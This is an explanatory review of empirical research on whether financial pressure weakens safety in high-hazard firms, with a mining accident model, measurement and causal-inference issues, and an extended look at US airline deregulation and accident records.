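# Does Revenue Pressure Degrade Safety in High-Hazard Firms? The Empirical Evidence

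## Why might pressure to earn money weaken safety, and how can one tell?

A high-hazard firm is one whose ordinary operations can kill many people or cause lasting harm if controls fail. Examples include airlines, mining companies, oil refiners, chemical manufacturers, drug makers and operators of nuclear reactors. These firms keep their controls working through safety practice, which means maintenance, training, staffing, inspection and rule-keeping. Safety practice takes time and money but brings in no revenue. When a mechanic checks an engine and finds nothing wrong, the airline has still paid for the work and lost some hours of flying.

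People have long asked whether firms skimp on safety when money is at stake. The question became a public dispute in the United States after 1978, when the federal government gave up its control of airline fares and routes, and people raise it again after most large industrial accidents. It is hard to answer partly because "revenue pressure" covers four different situations.

Cash pressure is low profit, heavy debt or costly borrowing that leaves a firm little money to spend on safety. For example, an airline that has lost money for two years might put off replacing its oldest aircraft. Production pressure is the push to produce more when each unit sells at a high price or a schedule is tight. When gold prices are high, a mine might send miners into ground too unstable to be worth working at ordinary prices. Target pressure arises when a profit goal is just within reach and a firm can meet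 it by cutting spending or speeding up work. A manager slightly short of the quarter's earnings forecast might cancel a training week. Price competition pushes prices down towards cost and removes the margin from which firms pay for safety. Critics of airline deregulation feared that airlines would cut maintenance spending to fund cheap fares.

These pressures do not rise and fall together. When the price of copper slumps, a copper mine comes under cash pressure but is relieved of production pressure, and when the price booms, the reverse happens.

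### Two effects of a higher price

Economists comparing individual firms have tended to find worse safety where profits were low or credit was tight, but those studying whole economies have found more workplace injuries in booms, when profits are high. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a small model in which both findings can be true. They designed it for metal mines, but the reasoning applies to any firm that cannot set the price it sells at.

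In the model, the number of accidents over a given period is

A(q, T(q), E)

where q is output, T is safety training and E is safety equipment. More output brings more accidents, and each further unit is more dangerous than the last, since a mine that wants more ore must go deeper or into worse ground. Training and equipment both reduce accidents, with diminishing returns. Training appears as T(q) because it uses up working time: the more the firm produces, the less time it has left to train. One can read T more broadly as everything that interrupts production, such as stopping machinery to clean it or propping a roof before anyone digs beneath it. E is what the firm can buy without stopping work.

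The firm chooses q and E to make its profit as large as possible:

p·q − κ·A(q, T(q), E) − R·E

Here p is the selling price and κ (kappa) is what an accident costs the firm through insurance premiums, bad publicity and higher wages for dangerous work. R, the cost of financing a unit of equipment, falls when p rises because lenders offer better terms to a firm whose product sells well. R also depends on x, which covers everything else about the firm's credit, such as its existing debts.

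Profit peaks where the price of one more unit of output equals the accident cost which that unit adds, both directly and through lost training, and where the last piece of equipment saves as much in accident costs as it costs to finance. Now let the price rise. Accidents change by

dA/dp = (∂A/∂q)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂T)(dT/dq)(dq/dp) + (∂A/∂E)(dE/dp)

The term (∂A/∂q)(dq/dp) is positive because a higher price leads the firm to produce more, and producing more is more dangerous. The training term is also positive because it multiplies two negatives: extra output reduces training, and training reduces accidents. Together these two terms reflect the opportunity cost of safety, the output a firm gives up when it stops or slows work to prevent accidents, which is worth more when the price is high. The equipment term, (∂A/∂E)(dE/dp), is negative because a higher price makes borrowing cheaper, so the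 firm buys more equipment and accidents fall. The theory doesn't determine whether the positive terms outweigh the negative one, but Charles and colleagues found that they do in American metal mines.

Extra cash with no change in price works differently. Suppose a lender forgives a loan, so that R falls while p stays put. The condition that determines output contains p and κ but not R, so the firm has no reason to produce more, and its training time does not shrink either. Only equipment responds:

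dA/dx = (∂A/∂E)(dE/dx) < 0

Extra cash alone should therefore only reduce accidents. This result depends on the assumption that output, training and equipment affect accidents independently of one another. If they interact, extra cash can also change output, although Charles and colleagues report that their predictions remain largely unchanged.

The algebra implies that the equipment term is large only when the cost of finance, R, responds strongly to the selling price, as it does in a firm already short of credit. In a rich firm, R hardly changes, so the equipment term is close to zero and a price boom increases danger with little to offset it. A price slump should damage safety most in a firm deep in debt.

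The model contains no quarterly earnings target, but a target is easy to add. A firm that must satisfy creditors or shareholders by a certain date has a reason to speed up work even if the price of its product has not moved. The accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found higher injury rates in listed companies that only just met earnings expectations than in companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Heavier workloads were part of the reason, according to EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the 'Cost of Doing Business' at Some Companies?*

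### What an accident costs the firm

Much in this model depends on κ, the cost of an accident to the firm. If κ were zero, the firm would buy no safety equipment, however cheap the credit. Older theories give reasons why κ may be lower than the harm an accident does, and why it may drop just when the firm gets into trouble.

One reason is limited liability, which means that a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Shavell (1986) analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. If c is the cost of care, P(c) the probability of an accident and L the harm, the best level of care for society minimises c + P(c)·L. But a firm whose assets y are less than L can lose only y. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million and a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build a plant that is not worth the risk, and may then spend too little on making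 it safe. Shavell showed that where the law makes injurers pay regardless of fault, a firm with very few assets takes no care at all, and above some threshold care rises with assets.

Suppose a better valve costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of a $2 billion explosion by 0.1 percentage points. The valve prevents $2 million in expected harm, ten times its price. But a firm with $100 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the valve saves the firm only $100,000 in expected losses, and the firm does not buy it.

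This mechanism is separate from costly credit. A firm close to bankruptcy may see no reason to buy the valve even if it can find the money, and a new loan would not change that. The law can reduce the problem. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes due care owes nothing, which is a stronger incentive than just lowering the odds of having to pay, though a poor enough firm will ignore that too. Insurance helps where the insurer can observe how much care a firm takes and set its premium accordingly. Shavell doubted that insurers could always tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators, and Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, noted that airline premiums usually followed the whole industry's record rather than the individual carrier's.

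Shavell treats care as effort rather than spending, and his result is less certain if care costs money. A firm that a large accident would bankrupt then pays for care partly with money its victims would otherwise have collected, so care is cheaper to the firm. As a result, a firm whose assets fall only slightly short of the harm might take more care than a rich one. The theory is most reliable for firms with very few assets.

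Customers also discipline firms, but only weakly. Travellers can easily compare fares but not the safety of airlines. Crashes are too rare, and seem too random, for passengers to learn much from them, and Moses and Savage cite research in which crashes had little long-term effect on which airline people chose. A firm that cuts safety may therefore lose customers only later, if ever. Price competition strengthens the temptation to cut safety, because buyers notice a lower price at once.

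A firm in this position has a reputation to protect, and that reputation is worth most if the firm expects to be in business for years. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, showed that debt can make a firm's promise of high quality less credible, though it may make the promise more credible if the firm's assets would fetch a good price in liquidation. Firms do not always provide too little safety when customers cannot observe it. As Moses and Savage point out, passengers may overestimate the danger of flying, and in some models firms choose a high level of safety to build a reputation.

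A rival view is that well-run firms are both profitable and safe, because the habits that prevent accidents also prevent waste. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Getting Workplace Safety Right* argues that many manufacturers miss the lower costs and higher productivity that would come from investing in safety. But in a study of more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon between 1989 and 2014, those that provided safe workplaces were more likely to go out of business, according to a summary from Fisher College of Business, *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*.

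The cash-pressure and management theories both predict that profitable firms will have fewer accidents, so a simple correlation between profit and safety cannot distinguish them. If bad managers lose money and also neglect maintenance, unprofitable firms will have more accidents even though more cash would not have made them safer.

### What researchers can count

Spending on safety would be the natural thing to measure, but firms seldom record it. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found no systematic estimates, only scattered figures such as the $150 million that the drilling company Patterson-UTI estimated it had spent on training and safety improvements between 2001 and 2010. Much of the cost is working time, and firms record the hour a crew spends at a safety meeting as wages. Even where spending figures exist, lower spending need not mean lower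 safety. Moses and Savage observe, for example, that new twin-engine jets need much less maintenance than earlier models.

Counts of safety violations come from government inspectors rather than from the firm itself. But a firm can save money in ways that raise the risk of injury without breaking a rule. An accident also brings inspectors to the site, which can raise the violation count. To avoid this problem, Charles and colleagues used only the regular inspections that American law requires, four a year for an underground mine and two for a surface mine. They also counted separately the violations that inspectors attributed to a high degree of negligence by the operator.

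Aviation studies measure safety by accidents and incidents. An accident is an event with death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft; an incident is a hazardous event without them. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose 1990), a study of 35 large American airlines, counted about 87 incidents but only three accidents per million departures in the first half of the 1980s. Incidents therefore provide far more data, but of much poorer quality. What counts as a hazard is partly a matter of opinion, and a conscientious airline may report more of its incidents than a careless one. Reported near-collisions rose in the mid-1980s after new software began to log automatically every case of two aircraft passing too close. International flights in Rose's data had only 1 to 5 percent of the incidents expected from similar domestic flights. Rose suggests that much of this difference is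 due to underreporting, which seems likely.

Workplace injuries are more numerous still, and American employers must keep a log of them. Injury rates mostly describe personal safety, which means preventing everyday harm such as falls and cuts. A firm can improve at this while getting worse at process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. The standard example is BP's refinery at Texas City, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had cut the refinery's injury rate by 70 percent, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*, and a company spokesman said the lower rate had led BP to believe that conditions were improving. Contract workers had just returned from a lunch in honour of their good injury record when the unit exploded, according to Insurance Journal (2012). The same article says that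 company officials flew to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, in part to congratulate the crew on having had no injuries that led to lost working time, and that the rig exploded that day. Most of the statistical evidence on money and safety concerns injuries, so it is only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

That leaves major accidents themselves. They are what people fear, and nobody can easily hide one. There are, fortunately, very few of them.

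### Who reports an injury, and when

Injury figures are also a weak measure here because underreporting varies with the state of the business. A worker who expects layoffs may keep quiet about a sprained back. *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* (Boone and van Ours, 2006) proposed this as the reason recorded accidents fall in recessions. Across the rich countries in its data, non-fatal accidents fell when unemployment rose, while fatal accidents, which are harder to hide, showed no such pattern.

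Boone, van Ours and colleagues (2011) tested the idea in *Recessions are bad for workplace safety*, using the records of male blue-collar workers in Austria between 2000 and 2006. Workers who had reported an accident were more likely to lose their jobs afterwards, so the fear had some basis. Workers reported fewer moderate accidents where dismissals at the firm were likely, but there was no such effect for severe accidents.

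When a firm is short of cash, workers fear for their jobs and report fewer of their injuries, so a study of cash pressure will tend to understate the harm. In a boom, workers feel more secure and report more freely, so a study of production pressure will tend to overstate it. The usual check is to repeat the analysis with injuries too serious to conceal. Charles and colleagues did this with traumatic injuries, and again with injuries that led to death, permanent disability or days off work. Rose notes that if struggling airlines report a smaller share of their incidents, they will appear safer than they are, which would make it harder to find that low profits are dangerous.

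### From correlation to cause

Cohn and Wardlaw describe an experiment that would answer the question, in which researchers give extra money to one of two identical firms at random and then compare injuries at both. Nobody has run this experiment, and firms with money differ from firms without it in many other ways. Cohn and Wardlaw list several differences that could produce a false link between finances and injuries. Heavy machinery is dangerous but also good collateral, so firms that use it may borrow more. Fast-growing firms spend cash quickly and employ many beginners. Poor managers waste money and neglect standards.

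Reverse causation is another problem, because accidents can make a firm poorer through repairs, compensation, higher premiums and lost customers. To address this, Rose compared each year's accidents with the previous year's profits, which those accidents could not have reduced. One can also check whether injuries follow debt or precede it. A study of world metal prices avoids the problem more completely, because no single American mine is large enough for an accident there to move the price of gold.

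Researchers usually account for lasting differences between firms with fixed effects, a method that compares each firm with itself over time. Suppose one airline is always both richer and safer than another because its managers are better. The researcher ignores that difference and checks only whether each airline has more accidents after its own bad years than after its own good ones. Charles and colleagues achieve the same thing by measuring how each mine changes from one quarter to the same quarter a year later, which also removes seasonal effects. Fixed effects discard all the information in differences between firms, which may be most of the information available. They also cannot rule out a cause that changes within a firm. If a new chief executive ruins both the profits and the maintenance programme, low profit will coincide with poor safety, but money may not be the cause.

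Difference-in-differences comes closer to the ideal experiment. The researcher finds an event that affected some firms but not others, then compares how the two groups changed. Suppose injuries per hundred workers fall from 5.0 to 4.5 in firms that received a windfall and from 5.0 to 4.8 in similar firms that did not. The estimated effect of the windfall is a reduction of 0.3. The method assumes that injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the rates moved together beforehand. Cohn and Wardlaw applied the method to a 2004 tax holiday on profits that companies brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and the large oil price swings of the 2000s. Each shock affected largely different firms, so a hidden cause would have to bias the results in the same direction on three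 unrelated occasions.

One more technical point has consequences for which studies to believe. Accidents and injuries are counts, and most counts in this field are small, with many zeros. The usual statistical model for such data is the Poisson model. In Rose's version,

expected accidents = departures × exp(b₁·profitability + b₂·flight length + …)

so that a given change in profitability raises or lowers the accident rate by a fixed percentage, whatever the rate was to begin with. Many researchers have instead added one to the count, taken the logarithm and run an ordinary regression. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, showed how badly this can go wrong. Adding one distorts small numbers more than large ones: when injuries double from 10 to 20, the adjusted figure rises by 91 percent, but when they double from 1 to 2 it rises by only 50 percent. The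 estimate then has no clear meaning and can even have the wrong sign. When Cohn and colleagues re-estimated results from six published papers, on patents and toxic emissions, three of them changed sign under a Poisson model. Fixed effects also work well in a Poisson model, which is not true of most of the alternatives. Charles and colleagues did add a small constant before taking logarithms, but they report almost identical results from a Poisson model, so the objection does little harm to their findings.

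### How many accidents a study needs

A better statistical model cannot make up for having too few accidents to study. Rose estimated that an airline with an operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) 7.6 percentage points higher would have 7.4 percent fewer accidents. A study would need to observe many accidents to distinguish a difference of that size from chance.

To detect an accident rate 7.4 percent higher in one of two groups with the same number of flights, a study needs roughly 3,100 accidents in each group. This assumes the usual standard, a test at 5 percent significance (a false alarm one time in twenty) with 80 percent power (a real difference detected four times in five). Chance makes the gap between the two accident counts vary, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of their sum. To meet the standard, the true gap must be about 2.8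 times that standard deviation (1.96 for the significance plus 0.84 for the power). Counts of 2,970 and 3,190 are just large enough, since the gap is 220 and the standard deviation is 78. If the second group's rate is 7.4 percent lower instead, the study needs about 2,700 accidents in each group.

Rose's data cover 726 airline-years with an average of 1.348 accidents each, or about 980 accidents over three decades. If the flights were split evenly into a safer and a more dangerous group, the groups would have about 472 and 507 accidents. The difference of 35 is only slightly larger than its standard deviation of 31, so the test would detect it about one time in five. A difference in fatal accidents would be much harder to detect because the whole sample contains only about 120.

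A regression that treats profit margin as a continuous measure needs fewer accidents than a comparison of two groups of airlines, because it uses the full range of margins. Under ideal conditions, about 1,500 accidents would be enough to detect an effect of this size, and control variables raise the number. Rose's sample, though much larger than those in earlier studies, still falls short of that. The earlier studies mostly found no link between airline finances and accidents, but they had only a few years of data on a handful of carriers and could scarcely have detected one, so their null results are very weak evidence that no link exists.

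### Why disaster inquiries cannot settle it

Disasters are too rare for statistics, but an inquiry can study a single one in depth. Investigators can read the budget memos, interview the operators and trace a decision from head office down to a broken instrument, which no regression can do. They also examine process safety, which injury rates measure poorly. After the Texas City disaster, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, concluded that cost-cutting by Amoco and then by BP had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. Its chairwoman said that cost-cutting, production pressures and a failure to invest had "caused a progressive deterioration of safety at the refinery".

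Investigators examine only the sites where a disaster has happened. Suppose 60 of 100 refineries cut their budgets sharply, and disasters then occur at three of those 60 and two of the other 40. Investigators will find cost-cutting behind most of the disasters, and each report may be accurate. Yet the disaster rate is 5% in both groups, so the refineries that made cuts were no more likely to have a disaster. Nobody could learn this from the reports, because no one investigates the 57 refineries that made cuts and had no disaster.

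Hindsight also makes causes hard to judge, because almost every large firm has turned down a request for money at some point, and after an explosion the refusal looks like a cause. Even people who examined the same explosion could disagree about this. BP's own investigation of the Texas City explosion did not identify earlier budget decisions as a critical factor. CBS News reported that BP had ordered a 25 percent cut in fixed spending at its refineries, so the order alone cannot explain why the one at Texas City exploded. To judge the order's effect, one would have to know what the other refineries cut and how close any of them came to a similar accident.

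## Did airlines become less safe after deregulation?

From 1938 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, controlled the fares and routes of airlines flying between American states. Airlines could not undercut each other, so they competed on service. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out these controls by 1983, and the Board closed two years later. The Act left safety regulation in place, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), continued to certify airlines and pilots and inspect their work.

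The Act introduced price competition. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, McKenzie (1991), an economist who favoured deregulation, set out the critics' best argument. If airlines had exceeded the FAA's minimum standards while fares were fixed, they could now save money by falling back to the minimum, without breaking any rule. Other critics expected airlines to break the rules. One, whom Rose (1987) quotes in *Financial Influences on Airline Safety*, wrote that competition "forces many if not all companies to cheat and cut corners".

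Some early signs supported the fear that deregulation would make airlines less safe. In the mid-1980s the FAA imposed record fines on American, Pan Am and Eastern for maintenance and safety violations. In a 1986 survey by the pilots' union, 10 percent of pilots said their airline often pressed them to fly with more equipment out of order than the rules allowed, and another 40 percent said this happened sometimes. Savage (1999) describes the survey in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States* but warns that the union was not an unbiased source.

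### Accidents before and after 1978

Rose tested whether accidents departed from their long-run trend after 1978, using the equation

log(accident rate) = b₀ + b₁·year + b₂·D

where D is 1 from 1978 onwards and 0 before. The coefficient b₁ measures the steady improvement and b₂ any jump at deregulation. Between 1955 and 1986, accidents per 100,000 departures on large airlines fell by 6.4 percent a year. The rate after 1978 was slightly below the trend, but by no more than chance could explain. In a later survey of the research, *Fear of Flying?*, Rose (1991) extended the data to 1990 and again found no significant break, although the last four years lay slightly above the trend.

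Simple before-and-after comparisons look more impressive but are weaker evidence of deregulation's effect. McKenzie reports that major airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 from 1978 to 1990. Rose reports that accidents per flight fell by 54 percent between the decade before deregulation and the decade after. But an improvement of 6.4 percent a year would have cut the rate by nearly half in ten years anyway.

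Critics of deregulation pointed to reported near-misses, which rose from 311 in 1982 to 1,058 in 1987. McKenzie replied that 1982 was an unusually low starting point and that the count had fallen to 456 by 1990, below the 504 of 1978. The count also depends heavily on whether pilots who report near-misses risk penalties. Pilots had immunity from 1968 to 1971, and when it ended, the count fell from 1,350 to 231 in a single year.

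Looking at the causes of accidents tests the critics' theory more directly. If airlines had skimped on maintenance, more accidents should have begun with equipment failure. Oster and Zorn (1987), in *Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety*, sorted each accident on established jet airlines by the event that started it. Accidents that began with equipment failure fell from 1.49 per million departures in 1970–78 to 0.43 in 1979–85, and those due to pilot error fell from 0.54 to 0.21.

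Oster and Zorn had to put nine recent accidents under "other" because investigators had not yet reported on them, so their equipment-failure rate for the later period may be too low. Their rates imply about 12 equipment-failure accidents after 1978. Even if all nine of the others were also equipment failures, the rate would be about 0.76, half its earlier level. A bigger weakness is that aircraft were also improving, so equipment failures could have fallen even if maintenance had become somewhat worse.

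### Why a later study found accidents rising

Raghavan and Rhoades (2005), in *Revisiting the relationship between profitability and air carrier safety*, came to a much less comfortable conclusion: accidents per departure had been increasing since 1978. Most of the conflict with Rose disappears once one separates the decades and the measures. Savage calculated the average yearly change in each for large airlines:

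| Decade | Accidents per departure | Fatal accidents per departure | Passenger deaths per passenger-mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | −0.4% | −2.2% | −3.7% |
| 1960s | −5.6% | −3.9% | −14.1% |
| 1970s | −8.2% | −7.9% | −7.4% |
| 1980s | −2.1% | +0.6% | −16.4% |
| 1990s (to 1996) | +0.8% | −13.4% | +32.8% |

Five crashes between 1994 and 1996 that killed nearly everyone aboard distort the last two death figures. Over the 1980s and 1990s, deaths per passenger-mile fell by 4.3 percent a year.

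Accidents per departure fell steeply until about 1980 and then stopped falling, but Rose's data ended too early to show much of this. The starting year probably matters too, because Rose's trend began in 1955 and was less steep for including some years of slow improvement. Savage fitted a trend to 1960–78 only, and accident rates after 1978 were well above it. But he still found no break when he repeated Rose's regression with data up to 1996, so the result depends on which of these two reasonable tests is used.

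Deaths per passenger-mile kept falling partly because people flew further. The average journey grew from 825 to 990 miles after 1978, but most of the danger lies in take-off and landing, so longer flights are not much riskier. If flights become 20 percent longer and the risk of each flight stays the same, deaths per mile drop by 17 percent. Crashes also became easier to survive, with the average accident killing 80 percent of passengers in the 1950s and under 40 percent by the 1990s.

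A 1997 rule change may have added to the rise that Raghavan and Rhoades found. That year, the FAA moved commuter aircraft with 10 to 30 seats into the same category as large airliners. In the years just before, these smaller aircraft had 4.41 accidents per million departures, compared with 2.98 for the large-airline category. Adding them could therefore raise the category's accident rate even if no airline became less safe.

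None of this shows whether deregulation caused the improvement to stall. Savage attributes the stall to a standstill in technology, since airlines in 1996 still relied on the Boeing 727s and DC-9s they had flown in 1980. Anyone blaming deregulation would have to argue that airlines with protected profits would have replaced these jets sooner and with safer ones. Savage considers this speculative and notes that falling fuel prices gave any airline a reason to keep its older aircraft.

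### Maintenance, pilots and inspectors

Safety practice could have changed without affecting accidents. The best evidence on maintenance comes from Kennet's *Did Deregulation Affect Aircraft Engine Maintenance?* (1993), which used engine histories from the manufacturer Pratt & Whitney. Rose reports that an earlier version of the study covered 42 engines at seven airlines. Kennet found that airlines ran their engines for significantly more hours between major overhauls after deregulation, even after he controlled for other influences on the timing. But engines did not shut down in flight more often. Kennet concluded that airlines had responded to competition by choosing better service intervals, and perhaps by doing better work at each overhaul while paying less attention to minor problems in between.

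*A Structural Model of Aircraft Engine Maintenance* (Kennet, 1994) models how an airline decides when to overhaul an engine. The airline compares the cost of continuing to fly the engine, including the risk that it fails, with the cost of an overhaul, and overhauls it when that is cheaper. Kennet found that this model fitted the engine histories after deregulation but not before. It seems that price competition did make airlines treat maintenance as a cost to minimise, as critics had feared, but that the intervals between overhauls before deregulation had been shorter than safety required.

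The second half of that conclusion is less certain. In-flight shutdowns are rare, so a sample this small could miss a modest increase. The airline in the model also considers only its own costs, which can be less than the harm a crash causes, so the interval that minimizes them may still be too long for its passengers.

Other safety practices got worse. Moses and Savage cite a Flight Safety Foundation report that rapid growth had left airlines with less experienced pilots, especially at commuter and smaller jet airlines. Government inspection also weakened. The number of large jet airlines rose from 60 in 1978 to 148 in 1985 while the FAA lost staff, so inspectors per airline fell from 4 to 1.5. An FAA official admitted that routine inspections "were mostly left undone" while staff certified new operators. The agency began to reverse this in 1984 with a series of large audits, which led to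 the record fines. Some of the apparent rise in violations therefore came from closer inspection.

### New airlines

Deregulation let in dozens of new jet airlines, and whether they were more dangerous than established ones depends on the measure used. Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler compared 25 new airlines with 20 established ones between 1982 and 1985. Savage reports that they found no sign that the new airlines did worse on accidents, near-misses or FAA inspections, and weak evidence that the new airlines spent relatively more on maintenance.

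Barnett and Higgins (1989), in *Airline Safety*, measured passengers' risk of death instead, weighting each fatal accident by the share of passengers it killed. In 1979–86, the risk was 1 in 11.8 million flights on established domestic airlines and 1 in 870,000 on 19 new jet airlines. Across the industry, the risk fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86, but they estimated that the new airlines had reduced this improvement by nearly half.

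This result rests on three fatal accidents at three airlines; the other 16 had none. Oster and Zorn's figures for a similar group help show how much chance might explain. Their newer jet airlines also had three fatal accidents, or 0.90 per million departures, compared with 0.22 for established airlines. At the established airlines' rate, the newer airlines would be expected to have about 0.7 accidents, and three or more would occur by chance roughly one time in 25. But one of the three accidents was at World Airways, which had long flown charters with the same type of aircraft before it began scheduled flights. Without that accident, two remain, and two or more would occur by chance about one time in six.

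McKenzie instead challenged Barnett and Higgins's assumption that established airlines would have been just as safe without deregulation. He argued that deregulation might have made them safer, because the traffic it created gave them more experience, and Rose had found fewer accidents at more experienced airlines. That is possible, but he offers little direct evidence that it happened.

The next generation of new airlines had a more clearly mixed record. For 1991–95, Savage found 7.59 accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures at new jet airlines and 5.05 at established ones. The new airlines also had more near-misses, but their pilots broke fewer flying rules.

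One of these airlines, ValuJet, became the critics' strongest example. In 1996 one of its DC-9s caught fire in flight and crashed near Miami. Reports of maintenance irregularities and earlier in-flight problems followed. ValuJet suspended its operations, and senior FAA officials resigned or retired. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, had already criticised the FAA's inspection programmes in 31 reports since 1985. Until the crash, the FAA also had a legal duty to promote aviation. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation, blamed this duty for the agency's closeness to the airlines it regulated.

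The ValuJet crash shows that a new low-fare airline and a weak inspector can fail together, but a single crash can't show how often this happens. That year, the General Accounting Office found that jet airlines less than five years old had more incidents and faced more FAA enforcement actions than older ones. But new airlines made so few flights that Savage roughly estimates their effect at only 1.3 extra deaths a year.

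### Commuter airlines on short routes

Deregulation probably led to more deaths on short routes to small towns, where commuter airlines flying small propeller aircraft replaced jet airlines. In 1979–85, commuter airlines had 1.27 passenger deaths per million boardings, more than three times the major jet airlines' rate of 0.38.

Oster and Zorn showed that this comparison exaggerates the danger. The replacements were mostly large commuter airlines, and the 20 largest had only 0.67 deaths per million boardings. They also made fewer stops. In 60 markets where they replaced jets, the average number of intermediate stops fell from 0.59 to 0.30. Rose multiplied each death rate by one plus the average number of stops to get the risk of a whole trip, which was 0.60 deaths per million trips by jet (0.38 × 1.59) and 0.87 by commuter aircraft (0.67 × 1.30). The change of airline therefore raised the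 risk by 45 percent rather than by more than 200 percent.

Commuter flying as a whole was becoming much safer at the time. Its death rate in 1970–78 was 2.65 per million boardings, more than double the later rate. The FAA tightened its rules on commuter pilots, training and maintenance in 1978, the same year the Airline Deregulation Act loosened economic regulation.

Savage estimated that the switch to commuter aircraft caused 5 to 8 extra deaths a year, and that deregulation caused 9 to 12 in total once he included the effects of new airlines and airlines in financial trouble. He weighed these against 200 to 300 road deaths avoided each year because cheap fares drew people out of their cars. Estimates of that benefit vary widely. McKenzie and a colleague put it at almost 1,700 lives a year, which Rose found implausible because it would mean that most of the growth in air travel had come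 from drivers. A second, deliberately cautious calculation by McKenzie put it at 27 lives a year.

### What a falling accident rate can hide

Flying is now very safe. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), from the airlines' international trade association, records 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, down from 1.42 in 2024 and 1.61 in 2016. Deaths on board rose from 244 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, mostly because of two crashes, in Washington and Ahmedabad. These figures are not comparable with the older American ones because they are global and use IATA's own definition of an accident.

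Financial pressure could have harmed safety even during the long decline in accidents, because other improvements could have hidden the effect. Rose attributes the decline mainly to technology such as jet engines, radar, landing aids and flight simulators. Barnett and Higgins found that international flying also became far safer in the decade to 1986, which suggests that much of the improvement had little to do with American fare policy. If cuts in maintenance raised accidents by 10 percent while technology lowered them by 6.4 percent a year, the accident rate would return to its old level in about eighteen months.

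Rose's trend test would probably have missed a 10 percent increase in accidents. Large airlines had roughly 20 accidents a year in the 1980s, or about 180 in the nine years after deregulation that she first studied, and chance alone moves a total of that size by about 7.5 percent in either direction.

Harm may also take time to appear. As Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, even an airline that becomes very careless may go several years without a visible rise in crashes. Oster (2012) recalls that critics at a 1987 conference similarly argued that the industry as a whole had built up a stock of safety by exceeding the rules and was now using it up, with the accidents still to come. That argument was reasonable in 1987, but it has become less convincing with each decade that has passed without the predicted surge in accidents.

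Finally, an industry-wide accident rate averages together airlines under very different financial pressure. After 1978 some airlines went bankrupt while others prospered, and the average could hide a rise in accidents at the weak ones. Detecting that rise would require the records of individual airlines.

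## Do airlines in financial trouble have more accidents?

The first studies of individual airlines found no sign that financially weak ones were more dangerous. Devra Golbe's *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) compared 11 American "trunk" airlines, the largest in the country, in 1963–66 and again in 1967–70. The more profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, but Rose notes in her survey that this could have been due to chance. Golbe also studied only trunk airlines, among which a link has proved hardest to find.

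Rose's 1990 study covered 35 airlines of very different sizes from 1957 to 1986. In her main estimate, a margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate controls for average flight length, experience, the share of international flights, Alaskan conditions and changes common to the whole industry in each year.

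Taken alone, this result is weak. Its confidence interval runs from 14 percent fewer accidents to just under 1 percent more, and if there were no real effect, an estimate this far from zero would still occur about 7 percent of the time. William Evans found almost the same figure in 1989 for about 100 airlines, but his data covered some of the same years as Rose's. He also used profit margins from the same year as the accidents, so some of his airlines may have lost money because of their accidents.

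### Is bad management the real cause?

Rose's more convincing evidence comes from fixed effects, which compare each airline only with itself and so remove any lasting difference in the quality of airlines' managers. The same airline had more accidents after less profitable years. This link between profit and accidents was larger and more precisely estimated than without fixed effects, so lasting differences between managers can't be the whole explanation.

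The link between finances and accidents could have disappeared in this test, as the link between flight length and accidents did. Airlines that flew longer routes had more accidents per departure, but not when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The association apparently reflected lasting differences between airlines rather than any danger from longer flights.

Temporary upheavals could still explain the link. If an airline buys a rival and combines the two fleets, costs rise, and pilots and mechanics work with unfamiliar aircraft and procedures for a year or two. Profits fall and accidents rise, but extra cash might not have prevented either. Rapid expansion could have the same effect, because an airline pays for new aircraft and inexperienced crews before the new routes earn anything. Mergers and expansion were both common in the last years of Rose's data.

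### Small airlines and large ones

The link between profit and safety was strongest at small airlines. The table shows the changes in accidents and incidents that Rose's fixed-effects estimates imply when an airline's margin rises by five percentage points, for example from 2 to 7 percent. The accident figures cover 1957–86, and the incident figures cover 26 of the airlines in 1981–86.

| Departures per year | Airlines | Accidents | Reported incidents |
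|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | 15 | −13% | −19% |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | 14 | −9% | −13% |
| Over 225,000 | 6 | −3% (within chance) | +4% |

For small airlines, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, depending on which other financial measures Rose included. The accident data alone are too sparse to establish that small and large airlines differ, but the incident data show a clear difference. Large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable, which may reflect differences in reporting more than differences in danger.

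Rose suggests several reasons for the difference. Large airlines can borrow more easily and have more money of their own to fall back on. They would also find it harder to cut back on safety unnoticed, because they make so many flights that a decline shows up sooner in their records, and FAA inspectors may watch them more closely. The "small" group included fairly substantial airlines such as Air Florida and Midway. Rose had to leave out commuter airlines, where the effect might be larger still, because they did not publish reliable accounts.

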